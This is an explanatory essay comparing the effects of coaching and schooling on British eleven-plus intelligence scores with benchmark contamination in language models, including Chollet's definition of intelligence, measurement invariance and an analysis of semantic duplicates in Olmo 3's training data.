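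In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that takes account of exposure instead of trying to exclude it. No human is born knowing chess, he argued, so a strong player must have learned it, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. A machine's skill at chess is not the same evidence, because its developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the game or by supplying unlimited training data. At the extreme, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and play very well by looking up the nearest match, yet be useless at anything else.

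Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out some details, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task. Chollet describes their sum as the system's total exposure to information about the problem. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a solution that a system would still have to work out even if it had the simplest program that did perfectly on the training examples.

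Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task. For both, the value and the skill are set at 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25. The second has the same priors but needed experience of 0.7, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. The first system is twice as intelligent on this measure, although a benchmark would give them equal scores. A system that already contained the solution would have a generalisation difficulty of 0, so its result would also be 0.

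Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given solution, and no general method exists for finding that length. The definition is more useful as a guide to designing tests, and Chollet tried to follow it in his ARC-AGI puzzles.

Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many human abilities. They give the example of inspection time, the shortest time a person needs to see two lines to tell which is longer. The task requires essentially no learning, yet people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, also doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. Chollet did not present his definition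 as the only correct one.

The two definitions can lead to different judgements. If two models solve a problem that is new to both, but one trained on ten times as much relevant material, Gignac and Szodorai would rate them equally, while Chollet would rate the model with less exposure more highly. Under either definition, though, a high score on thoroughly practised material is weak evidence of intelligence.

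### What could be innate in a language model?

A language model has no obvious equivalent of birth. Before pretraining, its parameters are random, and it can only guess the answers in a school examination. If "innate" refers to whatever comes before all learning, only a model's design and training procedure are innate, and they include no knowledge of any subject.

Chollet divides what people are born with into knowledge and ways of learning. The knowledge includes a sense of small numbers and the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Chollet holds that a fair test must allow for this knowledge, but that the inborn ways of learning are part of intelligence itself. An untrained network has almost none of the knowledge, but its design and training procedure affect how much it learns from a given amount of text.

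By this reasoning, any intelligence belongs to the procedure that trains a network, and the finished network is only a product with skills. That fits a program that learns one game and then stops learning. It fits a language model less well, because a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no change to its parameters. If we therefore treated the trained model as the newborn, everything already in it would count as innate, including its knowledge of chemistry, which is far from what Burt meant by the word. In Chollet's formula, this change of starting point turns experience into priors, but the knowledge still counts as exposure.

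"Innate" can also suggest a fixed limit, as when Spearman compared general ability to height. Models have no such limit, since developers can change a model's abilities by training it further.

A model still has general ability if training enables it to solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, even though all of that ability came from training. The same is true of a child whose reasoning has improved through years of reading and school. How to interpret a test score depends on whether the training or schooling helped with many kinds of task or mainly with the ones on the test.

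### Three kinds of exposure

Candidates can meet test material beforehand in three ways:

| Kind of exposure | A child taking the eleven-plus | A language model taking a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Item exposure | Has seen the questions or close equivalents | The questions or close equivalents were in its training data |
| Task exposure | Has practised verbal reasoning papers | Has trained on other multiple-choice questions or word problems |
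| Subject exposure | Has had lessons on fractions | Has trained on chemistry textbooks |

AI researchers call item exposure "contamination". It is the most damaging kind of exposure, because a candidate who remembers an answer can get the mark without knowing the subject.

People learn chemistry through lessons, so those who have had lessons ought to score higher on a chemistry test. If the score is meant to show attainment, this subject exposure is one of the causes of that attainment. It becomes a problem only when someone reads the score as a measure of general ability.

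Task exposure falls between the two. A child who has practised multiple-choice papers may waste less time and so show more of what they know. But practice can also raise scores on a test meant to measure reasoning. Gignac and Szodorai describe research on a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. When people took the same 36 questions three times, about 45 days apart, they got about two more right each time. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the test and better test-taking strategies rather than better reasoning. Since the questions were the same each time, item exposure may also have helped.

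The boundaries aren't sharp. A reworded test question is still item exposure, and a different question of the same type is task exposure. A word problem with the same structure as a test question but new names and numbers could reasonably count as either.

### The argument against reading scores as general ability

The argument that exposure spoils these scores has three premises:

1. The questions draw on taught material.
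2. The people or models under comparison differ in their exposure to that material.
3. Exposure raises scores without an equal rise in general ability.

If all three are true, differences in score cannot be read as differences in general ability.

The first premise, that the questions came from school subjects, is not enough to make the critics' case against the eleven-plus or MMLU. As the Board of Education's committee recognised in 1924, differences in marks can still be a sign of ability if the candidates have had similar chances to learn. If every child in a county had the same arithmetic lessons and no other practice, all the material tested would have been taught, but unequal teaching could not explain why some did better than others.

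Adding that exposure was unequal is not enough either. Extra practice might make no difference to the score, or it might raise general ability by as much as it raised the score, in which case the better-taught candidates really would be more able. The third premise rules out both possibilities.

Research on memory shows that the third premise can be true. A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. In separate research, training people to remember digits did not help them remember letters. The two students' scores on a digit-span test would have suggested that they had extraordinary memories in general, but they had them only for digits. Few school subjects are as narrow as digit recall, so the result can't show how much of the benefit of an arithmetic lesson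 is limited to arithmetic.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions but only 303 in chemistry. A gain of ten percentage points in a model's accuracy in either subject would add about 176 correct answers in law but about 30 in chemistry. They think it absurd to say that fine-tuning a model on law makes it more generally intelligent, yet it could raise the model's overall score considerably. The model might really know more law, so the score could still be a fair record of attainment.

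Anastasi complained that critics of testing often used a weaker argument. They said that aptitude tests were supposed to measure innate potential, easily showed that no test could do so, and concluded that the tests were worthless. The three premises avoid this mistake because they don't involve innate potential. They also lead to a more modest conclusion, since a score distorted by exposure can still contain some information about ability.

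### How much exposure could distort a score

How much information remains depends on how widely the effects of exposure vary. In the simplest model:

score = ability + exposure effect

When ability and the exposure effect are uncorrelated, so that abler candidates are no more likely to have had extra exposure, the variance of the scores is the sum of their variances. If ability has a standard deviation of 15 and the exposure effect has one of 5, the variances are 225 and 25, and ability explains 225 ÷ 250, or 90%, of the variance in scores. If both standard deviations are 15, ability explains only 225 ÷ 450, or 50%.

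With normal distributions, a ten-point difference in score would reflect an average difference in ability of nine points in the first case and five in the second. Of two candidates picked at random, the higher scorer would also have the higher ability about 90% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. The scores could therefore be a good or a poor guide to ability even when all three premises are true.

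The average amount of exposure doesn't matter here. If coaching added exactly 30 points to every child's score, the differences between children would stay the same. The same paper can also measure ability better in one group than in another. Most of the variance might come from ability within one primary school, where the children have had similar lessons, but much more of it could come from exposure across a county with both large town schools and tiny rural ones.

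Exposure and ability may also be correlated. Able children might read more, and a developer with a large budget can both build a bigger network and train it on more text. If both standard deviations are 15 and the correlation is 0.5, the higher scorer is more able about 83% of the time, compared with 75% when ability and exposure are uncorrelated. The correlation makes the ranking more accurate, but a ten-point difference in score still reflects a difference of only five points in ability on average.

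Real scores also contain errors, which this model leaves out. Kearns separates errors caused by a question, such as confusing wording, from errors caused by the circumstances, such as a tired candidate. Adding more questions reduces the effect of confusing wording, because a candidate who is unlucky on one question may be lucky on another. But it doesn't remove the advantage of having studied the whole subject, because that helps on the new questions too.

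Researchers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the variance comes from ability and how much from exposure. Examiners who convert marks to standard scores set the standard deviation at 15 whether ability accounts for 90% of the variance or 50%. To separate the two, researchers need data on exposure or an experiment that changes it.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for a test that exposure does not distort. Measurement invariance holds if candidates of equal ability have the same chance of each possible score, whatever group they belong to. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, an article on psychological testing, gives a general version by the psychologist Gideon Mellenbergh that works for any characteristic, not just membership of a group. With exposure as the characteristic, the condition is:

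P(score | ability, exposure) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Once someone knows a candidate's ability, learning about the candidate's exposure should not change the score they expect. Exposure can still affect scores under this condition, but only by changing ability.

The simple model above does not meet the condition. If two children both have an ability of 100, and coaching adds ten points to one child's score and nothing to the other's, their expected scores are 110 and 100.

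A common way to test for invariance is to look at how each question behaves. Sühr and colleagues use a standard equation:

result on a question = starting level + loading × ability + error

The starting level is high if the question is easy, and the loading measures how strongly the result depends on ability. Exposure can change either. If lessons make a question easier for everyone who had them, the starting level rises. If candidates have memorised the answer, the loading among them falls towards zero, because they get it right whatever their ability.

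Invariance can fail through practice even when the questions are new each time. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, researchers gave people a set of ability tests in seven versions designed to be equally difficult. On the shape-pattern test, the difficulties and loadings of the questions differed between sessions, so a rise in scores couldn't be read simply as a rise in ability.

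*WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, notes that psychologists may need separate norms for different groups if a test is not invariant. The eleven-plus allowance for a child's age is a simple adjustment of this kind. Adjusting for exposure would be much harder, because examiners know every child's date of birth but not how much coaching each child has had.

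Researchers also need to identify candidates of equal ability. They often match candidates on total scores and look for questions that one group finds unexpectedly hard. If exposure has raised results on every question by a similar amount, no question will stand out. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related problem with benchmarks in several languages, where matching on ability is difficult because the language itself affects a model's overall performance. The paper reports no known earlier work that systematically applied this kind of invariance testing across languages to language-model benchmarks.

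Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models, because developers train them on different data and to different degrees. A benchmark can still show which model does best on a particular set of questions, but they object to treating the result as a measurement of intelligence.

### Ranking models and comparing them with people

Ranking models would be fairer if they had equal exposure. Suppose two models have abilities of 100 and 90, and exposure adds 20 points to each. They score 120 and 110, so both the order and the ten-point gap are correct. Model rankings have proved fairly stable in some areas. Sühr and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which models ranked in much the same order on new versions of two well-known tests, although their accuracy changed. They add that such stability depends on the models having trained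 on the same data.

Equal exposure among the models does not make their scores comparable with people's. Suppose a person has an ability of 105 and exposure adds only 5. The person scores 110, level with the weaker model and ten points behind the stronger one, despite having more ability than either. A leading language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so such a difference in exposure is likely in almost any school subject.

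The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that ability in people and ability in models are the same quantity on the same scale. Psychologists check the questions in a human test against the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr and colleagues argue that those checks don't carry over to language models, which may reach their answers in other ways. A question that separates able from less able pupils might separate models mainly by what was in their training data. In that case, researchers would have to show that the test measures the same thing in people and models before subtracting one score from the other.

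Chollet suggests that a fairer comparison would use a person and a machine that can learn the same range of tasks and start with similar knowledge. The tester would fix a level of skill that both can reach and compare how much experience each needs to reach it. A percentage on a school examination does not measure how much experience the candidate needed to achieve it.

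## What coaching and schooling did to children's test scores

In the early 1950s, British researchers repeatedly coached one group of children, left a similar group alone and compared their scores. Their results bear on the third premise, that exposure raises scores without an equal rise in general ability. Most of the researchers used intelligence tests, whose puzzles were not part of ordinary lessons. If coaching raised even those scores, examiners could not remove the effects of exposure just by avoiding school subjects.

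### Vernon's 14 points

In 1952 the educational psychologist Philip Vernon reviewed more than forty studies of practice, where children work through tests without being told the right answers, and coaching, where someone teaches them how to do the questions. He concluded that one practice test added 4 or 5 IQ points, and that four or five tests added about 10. Coaching added about 14 on average, and as much as 18 for bright children who had never seen such tests. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, a 14-point gain could turn an average child into a borderline candidate for grammar school.

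According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, James MacColl cited the figure in March 1952 and asked the Minister of Education, Florence Horsbrugh, for a uniform rule, either coaching for everyone or a complete ban. Horsbrugh did not think uniformity was possible and left the decision to local authorities. Alice Bacon replied that there was no satisfactory way to select children at eleven, and that the answer was comprehensive schools.

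In April, Christopher Hollis complained that authorities had first heard that coaching couldn't work and now heard that it sometimes could. Horsbrugh said that her ministry had suggested "a limited amount of practice and coaching" to authorities that asked (Hansard, 1952). When a later minister, David Eccles, was asked about correspondence colleges that promised grammar school places, he said he could not believe that anyone took such claims seriously (Hansard).

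Researchers at the National Foundation for Educational Research thought 14 points was much too high. They objected that many of the studies had design faults, and that some had used a handful of American undergraduates or a home-made test. *The effect of practice and coaching on the performance in intelligence tests* (Lister, 1956), a master's thesis at Durham University, describes the dispute and the experiments that followed. In the Foundation's own experiment, with 1,214 primary school children, the coached groups gained 5 or 6 points and their control groups gained about 3. In Southampton, children who took a weekly test and were also coached gained 9 or 10 points, children who only took the tests gained about 5, and a control group gained 2.

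In Manchester, practice raised scores more than coaching did. Children who took six practice tests gained 11 points, while those whose teachers coached them from a published book gained about 6 and a control group gained 4½. These children were younger than most eleven-plus candidates and had less experience of tests, so they probably had more to gain from practice.

By 1954 Vernon had lowered his estimate to 8 or 9 points for practice and coaching together. He added that about one child in six would still gain 14 or more.

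### Lister's experiment

Lister studied how practice and coaching affected the children whose places were most at stake. In the authority studied, 1,426 boys were competing for about 150 grammar school places and about 80 at a selective secondary modern school. They worked through three short practice tests before they all took a Moray House intelligence test in December 1954. The best third took a second in March 1955.

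In June and July, after learning their results, 170 boys near or above the borderline took part in the experiment. Lister assigned whole schools to three groups. The practice group, of 56 boys, took three more Moray House tests at weekly intervals without learning their scores. The coaching group, also of 56, took the same tests and had an hour of coaching on each, using a standard method. The control group, of 58, had ordinary lessons. All three groups then retook the two tests from the real examination.

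| Group | Gain on the December test | Gain on the March test | Total | Average per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Practice | 6.3 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Practice and coaching | 10.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

Lister's summary gives the totals, rounded to 5½, 11½ and 17½ points. These are sums over two tests, so Vernon's estimates should be compared with the last column instead. The coaching group's average gain of 8.8 points is close to Vernon's revised figure and well below 14.

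The control group also gained, because these boys had already taken both papers once and saw the same questions again. IQ scores allow for age, so the boys did not gain merely by being a few months older. They may also have been less nervous. In the two experimental groups, average scores rose by only 2 or 3 points between the two real examinations, but by about 5 on the next test, when nothing depended on the result. Lister suggested that examination conditions had held back the effect of practice. Ekstrom (1958), in *A Survey of the Literature on the Effect of Coaching*, found that control groups in many experiments made considerable gains, and attributed these largely to experience of the test.

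Children gained about 3 points more per test than the control group from practice alone, and about 6 more from practice with coaching. Lister concluded that coaching roughly doubled the benefit of practice.

That probably overstates the effect of the coaching. The coached boys started lower, averaging 115.7 on the December test against 119.0 in the practice group, and the two groups finished almost exactly level. Boys who already had very high scores tended to gain less, so the coached boys had more room to improve. A fairer comparison starts from the first June test, which both groups took before any coaching. Between then and the last test, the coaching group rose by 2.4 points and the practice group by 0.7. On that comparison, coaching added about 2 points to what the boys had gained from taking the tests.

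The benefit may also have faded quickly. The coached boys retook the December test the day after their last lesson and the March test a week later, and by then their lead over the practice group had shrunk. Ekstrom's review likewise found that the effect of coaching was not permanent.

Modern research supports the lower estimates. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once, with 134,436 participants. The average gain was 0.26 of a standard deviation, or about 4 IQ points. It was larger when people had coaching as well as practice, and when they retook the same form of the test.

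### How many places coaching would change

Godfrey Thomson replied to the critics in his 1952 lecture. Deary and colleagues quote his estimate that only about 5% of admissions would be "wrong", even if coaching worked as well as some people claimed. He assumed that one child in five had coaching. He said that a really clever child would get in without it, and that admitting a few misfits was a less serious mistake than keeping good candidates out. He therefore wanted authorities to provide plenty of places.

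The calculation also depends on how much of the examination coaching affects. Suppose grammar schools admit the top fifth of children, and coaching adds 14 points to the whole examination score of one child in five. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 24% of places would go to children who would have missed out if nobody had been coached. But many authorities gave an intelligence test alongside papers in English and arithmetic. If the three papers carry equal weight, correlate at about 0.8 with one another, and coaching raises only the intelligence score, the figure falls to about 8%. If the gain is 9 points instead of 14, it falls to about 5%.

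Thomson's estimate was therefore reasonable for an examination of that kind. It would be too low where tutors prepared children for every paper.

Lister estimated the effect from the boys' actual rankings. If there had been 39 grammar school places for each group, eight would have gone to different boys after practice and coaching, and seven after practice alone. Lister concluded that about 15% of places would go to different boys if selection followed a programme of practice and coaching. But five of the 39 places, or 13%, would have gone to different boys in the control group. Much of the change probably came from ordinary variation in a boy's score from day to day. With groups this small, a difference of two or three boys is weak evidence about coaching.

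Coaching has much less effect on the ranking of a whole age group than on decisions near the pass mark. In the simple model of ability plus exposure, suppose that half the children gain 9 points from coaching and the others gain nothing. If ability has a standard deviation of 15 and is unrelated to coaching, coaching accounts for only about 8% of the variance in scores. But a child who would score two points below the pass mark without coaching could pass with it, and so attend a different school.

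### A little practice for every child

The usual proposal in the 1950s was to give all children some practice before the examination. The idea dated back to 1920, when the American researchers Dunlap and Snyder gave 44 college students four versions of an army intelligence test. Average scores rose on the second and third versions, and they concluded that selection could be fair only if all candidates had old versions in advance to practise on.

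The proposal relies on diminishing returns from practice. In most of the British experiments, nearly all of the gains came by the third or fourth test. Once every child has had that much practice, families who pay for more should gain little.

The researchers disagreed about what schools should provide. Vernon suggested two practice tests and three hours of coaching, partly because familiarity with the test made children less afraid of it. The Foundation's researchers thought practice alone would offset private coaching and considered official coaching undesirable. Stephen Wiseman, one of the Manchester researchers, favoured three practice tests that children would mark themselves.

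In 1952 every eleven-plus candidate in Southampton, more than a thousand children, took a practice test and then had one coaching lesson a week for four weeks. On the next test, boys scored 4.3 points higher on average and girls 5.8 points higher. Schools in Wiltshire offered three lessons and a practice test, and average scores there rose by similar amounts.

Children given equal practice do not all gain equally. In Lister's coaching group, the change in a boy's total over the two tests ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 37. Margaret Donaldson, who had run a similar experiment, pointed out that coaching everyone might therefore change how well the tests predicted children's later progress. She added that researchers would have to follow the children up to find out whether prediction got better or worse. AI researchers have since proposed giving models equal practice, which raises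 the same question.

### Whether coaching improved reasoning

After the 1951 experiment in Southampton, the children retook other verbal and non-verbal tests from the original examination and gained less on these than on tests like the ones they had practised. If coaching had improved their general reasoning, they should have improved on many kinds of test. Ekstrom found a similar pattern in research on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Coaching on the test's own material raised scores considerably, but it was unclear whether coaching on similar material had a significant effect.

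Another way to check is to compare gains on different parts of an intelligence test. If practice raised whatever the general factor represents, people should improve most on the parts most closely related to that factor. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite a 2007 study by te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier among the evidence that people who retake a test improve most on the parts least related to the general factor. This evidence is indirect, because those parts might also be the ones with tricks that are easy to learn.

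*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* followed candidates into their later studies. Those who retook a test of cognitive ability scored half a standard deviation higher the second time. But candidates who needed two attempts to pass did less well academically than those who had earned the same score on their first, so the second score seems to have overstated their ability.

The same candidates also took a test of knowledge, and their second score on it was a better predictor than their first. They had probably studied between attempts, so the higher score reflected real learning.

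The evidence on practice and coaching for ability tests supports the third premise fairly well. Scores rise by several points, and much of the rise is limited to similar tests or doesn't last. The tests therefore lack measurement invariance, meaning that coached children tend to score higher than uncoached children of the same ability.

### What a year of school does

Schooling lasts much longer than coaching and covers far more, so its effects could be quite different. One of the best tests came from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Areas made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay on with others who could leave earlier. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports that these researchers used scores from an intelligence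 test that more than 100,000 men took on entering military service, and estimated that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points.

In 2018 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data of this general kind, with more than 600,000 people. An additional year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the method (*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*). *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the separate estimates:

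| What researchers compared | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 points |
| People with and without an additional year of basic education | 2.06 points |
| People with and without an additional year of higher education | 1.20 points |

The first comparison is particularly useful for the eleven-plus. Two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a whole year of schooling, and nobody chose which of them would start first. The third is weaker because people choose whether to go to university. Researchers try to allow for this by comparing people who had the same score on an earlier test. But test scores contain errors, so those who stayed in education may have been more able to begin with than their scores showed. *A formal model* questions whether higher education has even a small effect.

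It is harder to tell whether schooling raises general ability or only particular skills. Ritchie and colleagues studied this question using data on 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most had taken Moray House Test No. 12 at age eleven, and at about seventy they took ten tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed. The researchers compared three explanations for the link between years of schooling and later scores. In the first, schooling raised the general factor, which then raised all ten scores. In the second, it raised the general factor and also directly affected some tests. In the third, it only directly affected particular tests.

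The third explanation fitted best. In that model, schooling was linked directly to seven of the ten scores, most strongly to memory for a story, and had no link to the general factor. The result is suggestive, but the researchers could not choose who stayed at school, and error in the childhood score could have biased the result in the way already described. When they adjusted for that score by another method, the third explanation fitted only slightly better than the second.

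Even if the result is right, schooling may still have improved general ability in the ordinary sense. The seven tests included pattern and block puzzles and tests of memory and speed. Someone who improves on all of these can do more kinds of task, whether or not the improvement follows the statistical pattern of a general factor. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes several ways this could happen. School may teach useful strategies and test-taking skills, and its regular demands on memory and reasoning might strengthen those abilities.

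The third premise is therefore much less secure for schooling than for coaching. Some of what a child gains from a better school may be real ability, so it would be a mistake to subtract the whole gain from the child's score as if it came from coaching.

### The "tutor-proof" test

Families still differ in how much preparation they can buy. The Education Policy Institute's *11 Plus Examination Analysis* cites a 2016 poll of pupils aged 11 to 16, in which those from the most affluent families were twice as likely to have had private tuition as those from the least affluent. The poll covered all private tuition, not just tuition for the eleven-plus.

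The Centre for Evaluation and Monitoring (CEM), then part of Durham University, tried to solve the problem with secrecy instead of equal practice. It published no past papers or practice papers and described its tests to the public only in broad outline. In Schools Week's *Campaigners question 1m tutor proof 11 plus tests*, CEM's head of assessment development said the questions required children to solve problems and interpret new information, so rote learning would help less.

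Grammar schools in Buckinghamshire began using CEM's tests in 2013 and, according to the campaigner James Coombs, at first called them "tutor proof". Coombs later went to court to obtain the raw marks, but the First-tier Tribunal (2020) dismissed the appeal. According to the decision, CEM's position was that it had never called the tests "tutor proof" and had claimed only that they were "resistant to tutoring". The tribunal did not have to decide whether this was true. The Information Commissioner, who opposed the release of the marks, argued that a selling point need not be true to be commercially effective.

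The Tes article *Does 'tutor-proof' 11-plus let down the disadvantaged?* reported a campaign group's finding that the new test in Buckinghamshire had not improved the chances of poor and ethnic minority pupils. Research by the Education Policy Institute, which was part of the evidence before the tribunal, found that more privately educated children and fewer state school children passed there between 2014 and 2017. These figures can't show how well tutoring worked, because the mix of children who entered may also have changed, but they don't support the idea that the test had removed wealthier families' advantage.

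EMW Prep reported that all 13 Buckinghamshire grammar schools had arranged to return to their previous provider, GL Assessment, from September 2018. CEM said it had chosen not to bid for the contract again. Durham later sold CEM to the University of Cambridge.

### Reasoning papers and curriculum papers in Kent

Kent instead reduced the weight of reasoning in its test from two-thirds to one-third in 2014 and added papers based on the primary curriculum, hoping to reduce the effect of coaching. *The role of the eleven-plus test papers and appeals* examined the 2015 results. Among pupils at Kent's state primary schools, those eligible for free school meals, which go to children from poorer families, scored lower than the others on every paper, by 3.9 points in English, 6.8 in mathematics and 7.7 in reasoning.

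The reasoning paper was thus the least favourable to poorer children, although it was the furthest from what schools taught. Kent did not allow state primary schools to prepare pupils for the test, but private schools could. Among children with the same marks in English and mathematics, those from Kent's private schools scored 3.7 points higher in reasoning than those from its state schools. Nobody had recorded which children had coaching, so the difference could have other causes, though it is what we would expect if private schools and tutors were teaching children to do the reasoning questions. The researchers concluded that Kent's ban on preparation was well meant but probably increased inequality.

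A test of taught material can therefore be fairer than a test of untaught puzzles, because the school gives every child at least some preparation. Northern Ireland's transfer test is the clearest current example. But tutors can teach the curriculum too. *No one polices 11 plus*, by the anti-selection group Comprehensive Future, argues that a tutor-proof test is impossible because one-to-one tuition also raises marks in English and mathematics. Research on an earlier version of the Northern Ireland test, cited in the Kent study, found that nine months of sustained coaching had a substantial effect. When children had equal access to coaching, it raised their scores without greatly changing their ranking.

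Coaching for the reasoning paper accounted for only a small part of the difference in pass rates in Kent. Among state primary school children who took the test, 12% of those eligible for free school meals passed automatically, compared with 32% of the others. The researchers calculated that three extra points in reasoning for every child eligible for free school meals would raise that group's automatic pass rate to only 14%. Choosing the same number of children by their results in the national tests at the end of primary school would raise the group's rate to 16%. Most of the gap therefore also appeared in ordinary school attainment, where it could reflect differences in home life, teaching, tuition or ability built up over many years.

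## Test questions and close equivalents in training data

The boys in Lister's control group gained nearly three points per test when they retook the same papers. A language model can gain much more from item exposure, or contamination, because its training data may contain the same question many times along with its answer.

Contamination often happens by accident. Benchmark makers publish their questions for others to use, people copy the questions onto other web pages, and developers collect those pages for pretraining. Some questions were online before the benchmark existed. MMLU uses questions from free practice material. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, uses real bugs from open-source programs, and the programmers who fixed them had published their solutions.

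Test questions can also enter the training data during fine-tuning. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the model's last stage of training. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

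### How developers search for test questions

Most developers look for matching text and delete what they find. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for sequences of 13 words that appeared in both a test question and the training data. For GPT-4, it searched for matching strings of 50 characters.

These searches find copies but usually miss semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Suppose a test question asks how many of Maria's 12 apples remain after she gives away a third of them. A training example might ask how many of a dozen loaves a baker has left after selling one in every three. The arithmetic is the same, but the two texts have no long sequence of words in common.

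Another method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and then finds the training examples closest to each test question. This catches more rewordings, but it also picks up many texts that only share a topic. In Olmo 3's data, 60% to 85% of the closest matches were duplicates, but almost none of the lower-ranked matches were. A developer who deleted every close match would lose useful training data and still miss some duplicates.

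### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find candidate duplicates. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data for duplicates of problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions. For each problem, they took the 100 closest matches in each of five collections of training data, then used a language model to judge which were duplicates.

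Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists it has not yet processed, while the duplicate's solution calls itself on each inner list. The two programs look quite different, but anyone who had learned to write one could solve both problems.

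The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The language model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs. It missed more of the real duplicates, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. Since the search also covered only a small part of the pretraining data, the true figure for CodeForces is probably higher.

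However, the definition of a duplicate was broad. It included more general problems, as well as training examples that supplied the main idea of a solution. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that any large collection of beginners' code would probably contain. With problems this simple, item exposure is hard to separate from subject exposure, just as a child who has had lessons on fractions has already met the equivalent of many examination questions.

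Spiesberger and colleagues then tried several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's filters | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filters | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

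No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates. But the Olmo team had already filtered its data, so these were duplicates that its filtering had missed. The same filters would probably remove a larger share of the duplicates in unfiltered web text, which contains more exact copies.

### Training on half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, they used murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Each mystery comes from an outline of clues, so they could duplicate it by generating a new story from the same outline. They also tested the model on a related benchmark each time, to see whether any improvement carried over.

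| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Score before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, new stories from the same clues | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC's harder questions: 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, new solutions in Python | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

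On MuSR, the model gained 20 points even on mysteries with no duplicates in its training data, so it can't simply have remembered the answers. Training on non-duplicate texts with embeddings close to MuSR's made little difference.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. In the example above, training on the second way to flatten a list would produce shallow generalization if it helped with other MBPP exercises but not with HumanEval, a similar set of Python problems. In the experiment, however, training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, so the model seems to have learned something about programming that was useful beyond MBPP.

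Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised scores, and one combination of changes lowered them by more than 8 points. Training on exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the copied half and 6.5 points on the other half, but Olmo 3 had already trained on many of those puzzles. The evidence for shallow generalization is therefore clearest on MuSR.

Even there, the result depends on weak control tests. Olmo 3 scored only about 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC is a poor control for ZebraLogic because it tests science rather than logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the flat control scores are only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer.

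### Gains at a realistic rate

Those experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally encounter. For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated the natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples to an MBPP problem were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 4 in every 10,000.

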